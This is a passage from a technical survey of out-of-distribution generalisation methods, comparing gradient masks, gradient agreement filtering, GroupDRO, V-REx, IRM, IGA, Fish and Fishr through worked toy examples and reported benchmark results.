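Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, use a smooth mask to train a small language model on the worked solutions of a larger one. They create their own environments by having the larger model rewrite each problem as four questions with the same logical structure, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science. They multiply each weight's average gradient by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of that weight's gradient across the four versions and τ is 0.5.

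The table compares the three masks on pairs of gradients from this section.

| Gradients | AND-mask | SAND-mask, τ = 0.9 | exp(−V/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 and 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.22 and −0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The exponential mask is never zero, so it has no dead zones. But this also means the masked gradient is zero only where the pooled gradient is, so descent with this mask can stop at exactly the same points as ordinary descent. In the two-bump landscape, the minimum u would still attract nearby runs. The zeros that create dead zones also protect against u, so a mask can't remove the dead zones and keep the protection.

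The AND-mask is not quite the limit of Cheng and colleagues' mask for large τ, although they describe it that way. For gradients of 0.9 and 1.1, V is 0.01, so with a τ of 1,000 their mask multiplies the component by 0.00005, while the AND-mask leaves it unchanged. Because V is a plain variance, their mask is also sensitive to the scale of the gradients. If a parameter's gradients are around 0.001, V is at most about a millionth, and their mask changes almost nothing unless something rescales the gradients first.

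They nevertheless report an accuracy of 79.4% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best alternative. Given the sensitivity to scale, I would want to know how far the mask's weights fell below 1 before crediting the mask with the gain. Another comparison is relevant to the choice of axes. They train through LoRA, which represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two small matrices, and applying the mask to the small matrices instead of the full matrix lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

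Gradient agreement filtering compares whole gradients, so it does not depend on the choice of axes. Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, apply it to small batches from a single dataset, without environment labels. They use cosine distance, which is 0 for gradients that point the same way, 1 for gradients at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The algorithm picks one batch's gradient at random and goes through the others in order, adding each one whose distance from the running sum is within a threshold. It then averages the gradients it has accepted. If it accepts none of the others, it skips the update.

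They chose this test after training an image classifier on pure noise. The network reached 100% training accuracy, while the distance between batch gradients stayed above 0.99 for all but the earliest steps. Memorisation therefore looked like a series of updates on which the batches disagreed. On an image dataset and a version of it with noisy labels, filtering raised validation accuracy by 0.2% to 18%.

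For crossing valleys, the two gradients are at right angles however the landscape is rotated, so the cosine distance between them is always 1. The filter therefore blocks all movement if its threshold is below 1 and allows all movement otherwise. Chaubard and colleagues searched for the best threshold between 0.95 and 1.05, a range that includes both behaviours. Near u in the two-bump landscape, the distance is 2, so the filter stalls just as the AND-mask does.

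A filter that compares whole gradients can still let through patterns that the environments don't share. In the chess model, the books' gradients (−2, 0, −2) and (0, −2, −2) have a cosine distance of 0.5, because both contain chess. The filter accepts them, so the model learns the arrows and handwriting along with the chess. The distance stays at 0.5 throughout training, so the model ends at (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), as with plain averaging. Parascandolo and colleagues had rejected cosine similarity because a single number for the whole gradient can't separate the patterns inside it.

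The result can also depend on the order of the batches, as Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose the gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the threshold is 0.95. If the filter starts from (1, 0) and (0, 1) comes next, it rejects (0, 1), accepts (1, 1) and returns (1, 0.5). If (1, 1) comes before (0, 1), it accepts all three and returns (0.67, 0.67).

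## Penalties on risk: IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO

Penalties on risk change the training objective, so an unshared minimum may no longer be a minimum, whereas a gradient mask keeps the pooled loss and blocks some of the steps down it. GroupDRO minimises the highest of the environments' risks, V-REx penalises the variance of those risks, and IRM searches for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. On the two-bump landscape, GroupDRO and V-REx can both reject the unshared minimum u. But on the two-environment regression, they rely on the shortcut more than plain averaging does, and only IRM moves towards the invariant solution.

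### What each objective minimises

GroupDRO is short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Sagawa and colleagues minimise

max_e R_e(θ),

where R_e is the risk, or expected loss, in group e. They assume that future data may mix the training groups in any proportions. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so no mixture can be worse than the worst single group. Because their groups combine a label with a shortcut, someone has to know what the shortcut is before training starts.

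Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, want protection against larger shifts. They assume that new environments differ from the training ones in the same ways as the training ones differ from each other, but perhaps by more. Their minimax version, MM-REx, therefore allows negative weights in the mixture. With two environments and a lower limit of −1 on the weights, it minimises twice the worse risk minus the better one. Pushing the limit towards minus infinity forces the risks to be equal. V-REx pursues the same goal with a smoother penalty:

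mean of the risks + β × variance of the risks.

The paper adds the penalty to the sum of the risks instead of their mean. With two environments, this would double every value of β below.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough to identify the causes of the label. In their linear case, an experimenter sets each input to three different values, one per environment. If the model gives an input the wrong weight, the model's risk is a quadratic function of the value set for that input. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the three risks cannot all be equal unless the weight is right. The proof requires the label to arise in the same way, with the same noise, in every environment.

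IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total risk on the condition that the same w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment. If Φ passed on the green background in the cow photographs, the best w would give it more weight in the country where more of the cows stand in pasture. No single w would then be best in both countries, so Φ has to drop the background.

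Checking this condition means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment, which is impractical during training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at 1, let Φ be the whole predictor, and penalise a slope. The result is IRMv1:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero if multiplying all the model's predictions by a factor close to 1 would not lower the risk in that environment. For a linear model with weights v, the slope is v·∇Rₑ(v).

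"Invariant Risk Minimization" first considers penalising the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier. In its regression example, this distance jumps at the invariant solution and shrinks towards zero as the representation gives more weight to the shortcut. Penalising the slope of each environment's risk with respect to w avoids both problems. Fixing w prevents training from shrinking Φ and enlarging w to compensate, which would make the penalty vanish without changing any prediction.

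### Tests on the two-bump landscape

In the two-bump landscape, L_B − L_A = 5g(θ − u), so B's loss is higher than A's everywhere and GroupDRO trains on B alone. On B's loss surface, u is the top of a hill of height 5, and the only minimum is the shared point s, where both losses are 3. With unlimited training time, about seven eighths of starts spread evenly over the square end at s. The rest begin on the far side of B's hill and move away onto the plain. Nearly all starts close to zero end at s, compared with 34% under averaging and 10% under the AND-mask. GroupDRO would also work if B were neutral at u, because the worse loss would be a flat 4 there.

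V-REx depends on β. Near u, write g for g(θ − u). The mean loss is 4 − 1.5g and the variance is 6.25g², so the objective is

4 − 1.5g + 6.25βg².

The V-REx objective equals 2.5 + 6.25β at u and 3 at s, so s has the lower value once β exceeds 0.08. But u is still a local minimum until β reaches 0.12. Above that, u becomes a local maximum surrounded by a ring of minima, at the distance where g = 0.12/β. For β = 1, the ring lies 1.03 from u, and the losses on it are 3.52 in A and 4.12 in B. A model on the ring has learned a little of A's pattern, which slightly raises its loss in B. Moving closer to u would reduce the mean loss but increase the variance by more.

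The dip at s slightly tilts the otherwise level ring, so descent along the ring leads to the side that faces s. For β between 0.12 and about 3, a barrier on that side keeps the model from reaching s. For larger β the barrier disappears and descent can eventually reach s, although the slope on the far side of the ring is too small to matter in practice. A model that starts at the origin, roughly where many networks begin, moves towards u unless β exceeds about 2.2.

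Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that V-REx lacks theoretical support and change its penalty slightly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the change as replacing the variance with its square root. This removes the ring. The standard deviation near u is 2.5g, so the objective is 4 − (1.5 − 2.5β)g, which has a minimum at u for β below 0.6 and a maximum there for β above 0.6. With two environments and β = 1, the mean plus the standard deviation equals the worse of the two risks, which is GroupDRO's objective. Values of β above 1 give MM-REx.

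IRMv1 can't be computed from the loss surfaces alone, because its penalty depends on how the loss changes when the predictions are rescaled. Two models with the same loss surfaces can even rank u and s in opposite orders. In the first example, each environment has one observation with a target of zero, and the model's output is the square root of the loss. The penalty, averaged over environments, is 50 at u and 36 at s, so the IRMv1 objective is lower at s once λ exceeds 0.04. In the second example, the target is √5 and the output is √5 minus the square root of the loss, which leaves the squared errors unchanged. At u, the model fits A perfectly and outputs zero in B, so rescaling can't reduce the loss in either environment. The penalty is therefore zero at u and about 3 at s, and the objective is lower at u for every λ.

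### Tests on the two-environment regression

The regression model gives weight a to X₁, the cause of the label, and weight b to X₂, the shortcut. Its risks in the two training environments, which have noise levels s = 1 and s = 4, are R₁ and R₄.

The pooled weights (2/7, 5/7) have a lower mean risk than the invariant weights (1, 0), a lower variance of risks (0.015 against 2.25) and a lower worst risk (0.84 against 4). They therefore give a lower V-REx objective for every β and a lower GroupDRO objective.

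The result is worse when the objectives are minimised fully instead of compared at two points. The risk with s = 4 is never below the risk with s = 1, so GroupDRO trains on the noisier environment alone and gives the shortcut a weight of 0.8. MM-REx with a lower limit of −1 minimises 2R₄ − R₁, which equals R₇, so it extrapolates to an environment with more label noise, where the shortcut is even more useful. V-REx with a very large β makes the risks equal, which is possible only at (0, 1). That model ignores the cause and has a risk of 1 in both environments.

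The IRMv1 penalty is zero at the invariant weights and 0.375 at the pooled weights, so the penalized objective is lower at the invariant weights once λ exceeds about 4.8. With two environments, only (1, 0) and (0, 0) have zero penalty in both, and the invariant weights, (1, 0), have the lower risk.

| Objective | Weights (a, b) at the minimum | Risk after X₂ changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.29, 0.71) | 5.5 |
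| GroupDRO | (0.20, 0.80) | 6.4 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | (0.19, 0.81) | 6.5 |
| MM-REx, lower limit −1 | (0.13, 0.88) | 7.3 |
| V-REx, β → ∞ | (0, 1) | 9.0 |
| IRMv1, λ = 5 | (0.71, 0.45) | 2.9 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | (0.93, 0.20) | 1.5 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | (1, 0) | 1.0 |

The penalized objective can be lower at the invariant weights than at the pooled ones and still have its minimum elsewhere. At λ = 5, the minimum gives the shortcut a weight b of 0.45. Near (1, 0), the risk falls in proportion to b, while the penalty rises only in proportion to b⁴, so the shortcut's weight at the minimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of λ. At λ = 10,000, it is still about 0.05.

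### Unequal noise

The two worked examples rank the objectives in opposite orders because of label noise. With squared error, extra noise in an environment's labels adds a constant to that environment's risk. In the regression, the invariant model's risks differ across environments only because of this noise, but V-REx and GroupDRO still penalize the model for the difference.

The same thing happens on the two-bump landscape if A's labels become noisier, adding 2 to L_A everywhere. The losses at s are now 5 and 3. GroupDRO's objective is lowest on a ring around u, where g = 0.4 and both losses are 4.4. For every value of β, V-REx's objective is now lower at u or on a ring near it than at s. The shapes of the two surfaces and the location of the shared minimum have not changed. Adding a constant also doesn't change any gradients, so it doesn't affect IRMv1's penalty.

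Krueger and colleagues report this weakness themselves. They show that equal risks in the regression lead to the causal model when only the noise in X₂ differs between environments, but to the model that uses only the effect when only the label noise differs. In one of their simulations of the second case, the squared error in V-REx's weights on the effects averaged about 19, compared with 0.1 for IRM.

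A natural fix is to subtract a baseline from each environment's risk before comparing the environments. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of the labels as the baseline, but it did not solve the problem and hurt performance on tasks where V-REx had worked. The correct baseline is the label noise, but measuring it requires the error of the invariant model, and that model is what training is supposed to find. In the regression, no baseline can make GroupDRO prefer the invariant weights, because the pooled weights have a lower risk in both environments.

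V-REx can work as intended when label noise is equal across environments. On Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong in every environment, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, close to IRM's 66.9%, while minimising the worst environment's risk gave 22.3%. Krueger and colleagues also found that V-REx did better than IRM when the environments contained different proportions of digits or colours, a shift that IRM is not designed to correct. V-REx therefore suits environments that differ in their inputs, while IRM suits those that differ in label noise.

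### Minima that IRMv1 adds

IRMv1 can create minima that the pooled loss does not have. Take a model that predicts θX, where X and Y have been scaled so that the mean of X² and the mean of XY are both 1. The risk is (1 − θ)² plus a constant, a single bowl with its minimum at θ = 1. The slope in the IRMv1 penalty is −2θ(1 − θ), so the penalty is

4θ²(1 − θ)².

It is zero at θ = 1 and also at θ = 0, because rescaling a prediction of zero changes nothing. When λ exceeds 2, the full objective has a second minimum at

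θ = ¼(1 − √(1 − 2/λ)).

For λ = 10, this minimum is at 0.026 and the top of the barrier is at 0.47. Descent from any start below 0.47 ends at a model that predicts almost nothing. This happens even if every environment has the same data, so the environments share the new minimum and an inconsistency score would not detect it.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that setting all the weights to zero is a trivial solution. For squared error, each environment's condition v·∇Rₑ(v) = 0 describes an ellipsoid in weight space, and all the ellipsoids pass through zero. Their intersection usually has several separate pieces, so the result depends on where training starts. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the risk term to rule out the zero model, which it does if the optimiser finds the global minimum.

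*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results that suggest optimisers do get stuck. With one of two optimisation methods, IRMv1 finished at a risk of 0.69 on all three of its classification tasks, in both training and testing. That is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss from assigning both classes equal probability for every input. With the other method, IRMv1 reached training risks of 0.40, 0.62 and 0.17 on the same tasks. The paper also proposes a penalty called MRI, whose test risks came closer to those of an oracle in most cases.

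### Penalties at zero loss

All three objectives lose their effect once a model fits every environment. If each loss is zero, so are the worst loss (GroupDRO) and the variance of the losses (V-REx), and rescaling correct predictions can't improve them (IRM). In Parascandolo and colleagues' landscape, the shared and unshared minima both have zero loss, so GroupDRO and V-REx are zero at both. They are also zero at the patchwork and chess-only solutions in the chess model, and IRMv1 doesn't separate those two solutions either.

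The penalties also don't change the path training takes in the chess model. When all weights start at zero, the two books' losses stay equal throughout training. V-REx therefore has no variance to penalise and GroupDRO has no worse book to favour, so both end at (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), as averaging does. Training with IRMv1 at λ = 10 stalls earlier, when the combined weight on each book's cues reaches 0.026, because the penalty in each book has the same form as in the one-parameter example, with this combined weight in place of θ.

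Krueger and colleagues observed the same effect in a network trained on Colored MNIST with ERM. The loss included neither the V-REx nor the IRMv1 penalty, but given enough time, the network minimised both by memorising the training set. Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO with standard settings did no better than ERM on the rarest faces, where both reached 41.1% accuracy. GroupDRO clearly beat ERM on those faces only when early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting all the training data.

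### Too few environments

IRM's main theoretical support comes from the linear case. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a solution that is invariant across sufficiently varied training environments is also invariant across all the environments their setup allows. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, which keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, they need about d − r + d/r training environments, a requirement they call pessimistic. For the two-input regression with one retained feature, the formula gives three, although two were enough above. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) stresses that the guarantee requires both the representation and the classifier to be linear. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a nonlinear version but could not.

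Rosenfeld and colleagues give a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, the label shifts the means of the invariant features in the same way in every environment, and shifts the means of the environmental features in a way that varies. They assume unlimited data, so that any failure comes from the objective. When the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, the best invariant predictor is the global minimum of IRM if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

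A classifier can satisfy IRM's condition and still rely on shortcuts. Suppose there are two shortcuts, each with noise of variance 1. In environment A the label shifts the first by 1 and the second by 0.5, and in environment B the shifts are 0.5 and 1. Each shortcut varies in strength, but their sum shifts by 1.5 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum has the same best weight in A and B, so it satisfies IRM's condition, and it predicts better than one that ignores the shortcuts. In a new environment with shifts of −1 and −1, the sum points to the wrong class. A third training environment with shifts of 1 and 1 would have ruled this classifier out, because the sum shifts by 2 there and no combination of the shortcuts has the same shift in all three.

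Each environment adds one such equation, so n environments can rule out fewer than n independent shortcuts. Images could have a very large number of environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, when the shortcuts are strong enough, a predictor can satisfy IRM's condition using only environmental features and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

Their nonlinear result concerns the penalised form of IRMv1. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and, like ERM, uses all the features elsewhere. Nearly all the training data fall in the first region, so the penalty is exponentially small in the number of environmental features. If a new environment differs enough from all the training environments, almost all its data fall in the second region. If the correlation between the environmental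 features and the label is also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples. They extend these results to V-REx and other alternatives to IRM.

This construction proves that a bad solution with an almost perfect score exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) add in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation recognise and memorise the training environments. They cite other researchers' argument that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. The result therefore provides little evidence about environments such as those of Colored MNIST, which contain the same digits and colours in different proportions.

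### When IRMv1 does worse than ERM

The failure that Kamath and colleagues found occurs even with unlimited data and fully overlapping environments. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, each +1 or −1. The first represents the digit and matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second represents the colour and matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

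| Objective | Training, colour 80% | Training, colour 75% | Test, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 approaches the linear version as λ grows. Here the linear version relies on the colour more than ERM does, and increasing λ makes IRMv1 rely on it more.

To see how this happens, let p be the model's output when both inputs are +1, and q its output when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1. Assume that reversing both inputs reverses the output. If the colour is wrong with probability c, the zero-slope condition is

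(0.9 − 0.8c)p² + (0.1 + 0.8c)q² = (0.9 − c)p + (c − 0.1)q.

Both sides are linear in c, so if the condition holds for two values of c, it holds for all values. Adding environments that differ only in colour therefore can't remove any of the four solutions. Two of them have p = q and so ignore the colour. These are the zero model and the model we want, which has p = q = 0.8. The other two satisfy p + q = 1.25, with values of 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. The solution with p = 0.956 uses the colour and has the lowest training loss of the four, so linear IRM picks it. Kamath and colleagues calculate that more environments would make linear IRM pick the digit-only model only if the colour were wrong between 29% and 71% of the time on average.

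The unwanted solutions satisfy the linear condition because it tests only whether rescaling all the predictions by the same factor would improve them. The unrestricted version of IRM rules these solutions out because its classifier can change each output separately, and it would correct the predictions for p and q by different amounts in different environments.

In trained networks the effect was weaker. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST, where the colour is the stronger signal. On the version that matches the table, the two performed about equally. IRMv1 did not do worse than ERM there, perhaps because training did not reach the global minimum. The failure became clearer when they used a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-input model.

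Even unrestricted IRM can select a predictor that does worse in new environments if several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two such predictors, one with a constant loss of 0.47 and the other with a loss of 0.47 + 0.09t, where t varies by environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If t is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which does worse than the first wherever t is positive. Both predictors use a feature with a stable relation to the label, but the second predictor's feature is informative less often in some environments than in others.

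Sampling noise can also make linear IRM fail. In one example, a digit matches the label 75% of the time in all three environments, while a colour matches it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Both versions of IRM find the digit-only predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed these percentages by half a point or less, about as much as random sampling might. After the change, no useful predictor satisfied the linear condition exactly, and linear IRM returned the zero model. A moderate λ allows such small violations, but a very large one penalises them as if they reflected real differences between the environments. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should grow with the amount of data, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

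*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the principle to learning without labels. A better penalty would not remove the limit that Zhou and colleagues' hardness result implies, because an objective could have its global minimum in the right place and every practical optimiser could still fail to find it.

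## Matching gradients and curvature across environments

The penalties on risk compare the environments' losses, while another group of penalties compares the derivatives of those losses. IGA (inter-environment gradient alignment) penalises differences between the environments' gradients. Fish rewards gradients that point the same way, and Fishr matches the spread of gradients across examples as a substitute for matching curvature that takes less computation. In the two-bump landscape, both environments' gradients are zero at the unshared minimum u, so IGA and Fish do not remove it and even make it harder for training to escape. Matching the Hessians themselves does remove it, but Fishr's substitute for the Hessian cannot represent the hill in environment B's loss.

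### IGA

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, start from the idea that a little extra training on one environment should not change a model's predictions. Take a step of size α on one environment's loss, and compare the resulting predictions with those after a step on the pooled loss. For small α, the average difference is roughly proportional to the variance of the environments' gradients,

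V(θ) = (1/m) Σₑ ‖∇Lₑ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖².

With two environments, V is a quarter of the squared distance between their gradients. IGA minimises

L(θ − α∇L(θ)) + λV(θ),

which is the pooled loss after one more step, plus the penalty. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives a plainer form that drops the extra step and adds λV to the sum of the risks.

Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example shows how much the extra step can matter. In it, X₁ has variance 1, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is kY plus noise, where k differs between environments. The invariant weights are (1, 0), but V is zero only at (2, 0). The pooled gradient there is (2, 0), so a step with α = 0.5 moves the weights to (1, 0). Without that step, a very large λ would leave the model at (2, 0), where its risk is 2, the same as always predicting zero.

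Unlike the AND-mask, IGA does not depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the parameters leaves the distance between two gradients unchanged. Koyama and Yamaguchi tested this on the linear version of the spirals task. With five environments, rotating the inputs raised the AND-mask's error from 0.01 to 0.50, while IGA's was 0.36 before and 0.35 after. But ERM's errors were almost the same as IGA's, so the penalty made little difference. With ten environments, IGA's error was 0.03 before rotation and 0.02 after, and ERM's was 0.06 before and 0.03 after.

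IGA did better on Colored MNIST, where its accuracy in the worst environment was 62.0%, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. In a harder version, a blue channel indicates whether the digit's usual label is mostly right or mostly wrong, so a model needs both the digit and the blue channel. IGA reached 59.4% and IRM 43.0%, while the best predictor that uses only the digit gets 25%.

These results required computing gradients on the full training set at every step. With small batches, two environments with identical true gradients still have different estimated gradients. If each estimate has independent noise of variance σ² per parameter, V rises by σ²/2 per parameter, and minimizing V then means reducing sampling noise as well as real differences between the environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good predictor with smaller batches, which kept them from using larger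 image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Fish

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward the inner product of the environments' gradients. For two environments, the objective is

L(θ) − γ ∇L_A(θ)·∇L_B(θ),

and with more environments the second term covers every pair. A positive inner product means that a small step down one environment's loss also lowers the other's. Minimising this objective directly requires second derivatives, so they propose a cheaper algorithm called Fish:

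1. Copy the model's parameters.
2. Go through the environments in random order. For each one, update the copy with a gradient step of size α on a batch from that environment.
3. Move the original parameters a fraction ε of the way towards the copy, and start again.

The algorithm works because the second environment's gradient is computed after the first step. If g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients at the starting point and H₂ is the second Hessian, the second gradient is approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁. Averaging over both orders gives an expected movement of

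−α(g₁ + g₂) + ½α²∇(g₁·g₂).

The first term is ordinary descent, and the second increases the inner product. (One line of the paper's appendix has the wrong sign on the second term, but the general formula after it has the right sign.) With two environments, Fish therefore approximates the objective above with γ = α/4.

Fish converges slightly faster than plain averaging near the unshared minimum u, but slightly slower near the shared minimum s. The curvatures near u are 16 in A and −4 in B. Starting at a distance of 0.1 from u with α = 0.01, Fish's step on A reduces the distance to 0.084, and its step on B increases it to 0.0874. Plain averaging with the same total step size reduces the distance to 0.0880. Near s, where both curvatures are 4, the same calculation gives 0.0922 for Fish and 0.0920 for plain averaging.

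Shi and colleagues nevertheless found large benefits on tasks built around shortcuts. In one task, a network must tell squares from ovals, and each environment has its own pair of colours that reveals the shape. In the test images, the training colours are reassigned at random. All methods reached 100% training accuracy. Fish exceeded 90% test accuracy with ten or more environments, whereas ERM stayed near chance up to 20 environments and needed 40 to reach 95%. When the researchers formed batches at random instead of by environment, Fish fell to 50% with ten environments. The benefit therefore came from using the environment labels, not merely from taking several small steps in a row.

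Since every method fitted the training data, the difference probably arose before training reached the minimum. While a network is still learning, shape lowers the loss in every environment, but a colour lowers it in only one. The inner product of the gradients then favours shape, although it is zero once the gradients are. But Fish does not always eliminate the shortcuts. In a small linear example, it raised test accuracy from 57% to 93%, but the weight on each of the two training shortcuts was still half the weight on the invariant feature.

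### What the penalties do to u and s

The table shows the effect of adding each penalty to the pooled loss of the two-bump landscape. The penalty in the last row is the average squared distance between each environment's Hessian and the mean Hessian, the measure from *Moment Alignment*.

| Objective | Value at u | Curvature at u | Value at s | Curvature at s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss | 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
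| IGA without the extra step | 2.5 | 6 + 200λ | 3 | 4 |
| Fish's objective | 2.5 | 6 + 128γ | 3 | 4 − 32γ |
| Hessian distance | 2.5 + 200λ | 6 − 3200λ | 3 | 4 |

At a small distance r from u, the gradients have lengths 16r and 4r and point in opposite directions. The pooled loss rises by 3r², IGA adds 100λr², and Fish adds 64γr². Both penalties are zero at u, so u still has the lower value under either one.

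The same penalties can keep a run from reaching u. IGA's penalty peaks at about 9.2λ at a distance of 0.5 from u and falls off on either side. With λ = 1, only runs that start within about 0.51 of u end there. These starts make up 5% of the square, compared with the 51% that lead to u under plain averaging. Runs that start farther out go to s if they start on the side facing s, while those on the far side drift onto the plain and practically stop. A run from the origin goes to s once λ exceeds 0.08, so IGA succeeds from the near-zero starts where the AND-mask usually stalled.

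Fish has a much narrower useful range of γ. A run from the origin goes to s if γ exceeds about 0.10, but s stops being a minimum once γ exceeds 0.125. This happens because the inner product is zero at s and positive on the slopes around it, so a large γ makes the objective lower on the slopes than at s. For γ = 1, the model settles on a ring 0.45 from s, where both losses are 3.33 instead of 3. The algorithm that needs less computation is unlikely to reach even γ = 0.10, which corresponds to α = 0.4, because a single step of that size on A near u would overshoot the minimum by more than five times the original distance.

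When Shi and colleagues optimised the objective directly, they divided the inner product by the gradients' lengths to keep the gradients from exploding. The normalised inner product is −1 everywhere near u and +1 everywhere near s, so the objective is lower around s than around u once γ exceeds 0.25. But because the normalised inner product is constant near u, it adds no gradient there, and descent that starts close to u still ends at u.

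Shi and colleagues criticise IGA because it is identical to ERM when ERM's solution is optimal in every training environment, and they say their own objective avoids this problem. But at such a point, the inner product of the environments' gradients is also zero. Fish does worse on the earlier landscape with two zero-loss minima. Near the unshared minimum, where valleys cross, the gradients are almost at right angles, and Fish leaves the curvature at 3.38. At the shared minimum, the gradients agree, and Fish lowers the curvature to 3.38 − 22.8γ. For γ above 0.15, only the unshared point is still a minimum.

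Neither penalty helps with the two-environment regression. The gradients match exactly only at (0, 1), which gives the cause no weight. IGA's penalty is 9 at the invariant weights (1, 0) and 0.73 at the pooled weights, so it moves the minimum further towards the shortcut, to (0.17, 0.88) when λ = 1. Fish's objective has its minimum at (0.34, 0.90) when γ = 0.04. When γ is above about 0.048, the objective has no minimum, because it falls without limit as the weights and their shared slopes grow.

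### Matching Hessians directly

Comparing Hessians reveals the difference between the curvatures 16 and −4. With the penalty in the last row of the table, u becomes a local maximum once λ exceeds 0.0019, and the objective is lowest at s once λ exceeds about 0.003. Of the three penalties in the table, only this one raises the objective at u.

Descent that starts near u still doesn't reach s. As the model moves away from u, the curvatures become more alike, and the pull of A's well stops it on a ring around u. The ring's radius grows with λ but never exceeds 0.71. At that radius, the losses are about 2.5 in A and 4.4 in B, so the model still fits A much better than B. V-REx produced a similar ring.

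Hessian matching has no effect in linear models with squared error, because the Hessian depends only on the inputs and the penalty is the same for all weights. It therefore cannot help with the two-environment regression or with the chess model, where the patchwork and chess-only solutions have identical Hessians. The penalty can affect training only if curvature depends on the parameters, as it does with cross-entropy loss or hidden layers.

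The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. It has one entry for every pair of weights, which comes to about 206 million entries even for a final layer with 14,343 weights, the size that Ramé and colleagues give for one image dataset. They therefore replace the Hessian with a quantity that takes less computation.

### Fishr's substitute for curvature

IGA and Fish average the gradients within each environment before comparing them. Fishr keeps the gradient of each example and calculates how much each component varies. Let vₑ be the list of these variances for environment e and v their mean over environments. The penalty is

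(1/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v‖².

Ramé and colleagues argue in three steps that matching these variances also matches the diagonals of the Hessians:

1. The Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix, the average product of per-example gradients when labels are drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. Using the actual labels instead gives nearly the same matrix, up to scale.
3. At a minimum, the mean gradient is zero, so the average squared gradient equals the variance.

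A classifier with a single parameter shows when the variance of the gradients matches the curvature. Suppose the model gives every input the same probability p of being positive, with the log-odds as its parameter, and a share q of the examples is positive. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature is p(1 − p) and the variance of the gradients is q(1 − q). The two are equal at the minimum, where p equals q. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.8, the curvature is about 0.01 but the variance is 0.16. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the second step has no full theoretical justification and depends on predictions that match the distribution of the labels.

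The first step already fails at u, because B's curvature there is −4 and a variance, being an average of squares, can't be negative. Ramé and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every environment has a minimum with positive curvature at the point in question.

Gradient variance also misrepresents A's curvature. A's loss at u is zero, so if no example can have a negative loss, every example in A is at its own minimum and has zero gradient. The variance is then 0, although the curvature is 16. Fishr is designed for cross-entropy, which does not reach zero at finite weights, so this well is not a typical case for it. B's variance depends on how much the gradients of its individual examples differ, which the average loss surface does not determine. If all of B's examples have the same loss surface, the variance is zero in both environments and so is Fishr's penalty at u. If the gradients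 differ, Fishr penalises u, but for the wrong reason, because it treats B as the more sharply curved environment.

Fishr penalizes differences in gradient variance across environments, and some of those differences would come from the gap in losses. For a classifier's output bias, each example's gradient is its prediction error, so the variance at a minimum is the mean squared error. Matching that variance across environments is therefore a version of V-REx, as Ramé and colleagues prove. Fishr also has V-REx's difficulty with unequal label noise. On the two-environment regression, its penalty is about 163 at the pooled weights and 10,116 at the invariant ones.

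Colored MNIST has the same label noise in every environment, and Fishr works well there. Ramé and colleagues kept the training settings that others had tuned for IRM and changed only the penalty. Test accuracy was 71.2% with Fishr, 67.2% with V-REx, 65.6% with IRM and 14.0% with ERM. A classifier that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Compared with ERM, Fishr reduced the squared gap between the environments' Hessian diagonals from 0.29 to 0.00027 and the squared gap between their losses from 0.01 to 0.000004. Because both gaps shrank together, the experiment can't show which reduction raised the accuracy.

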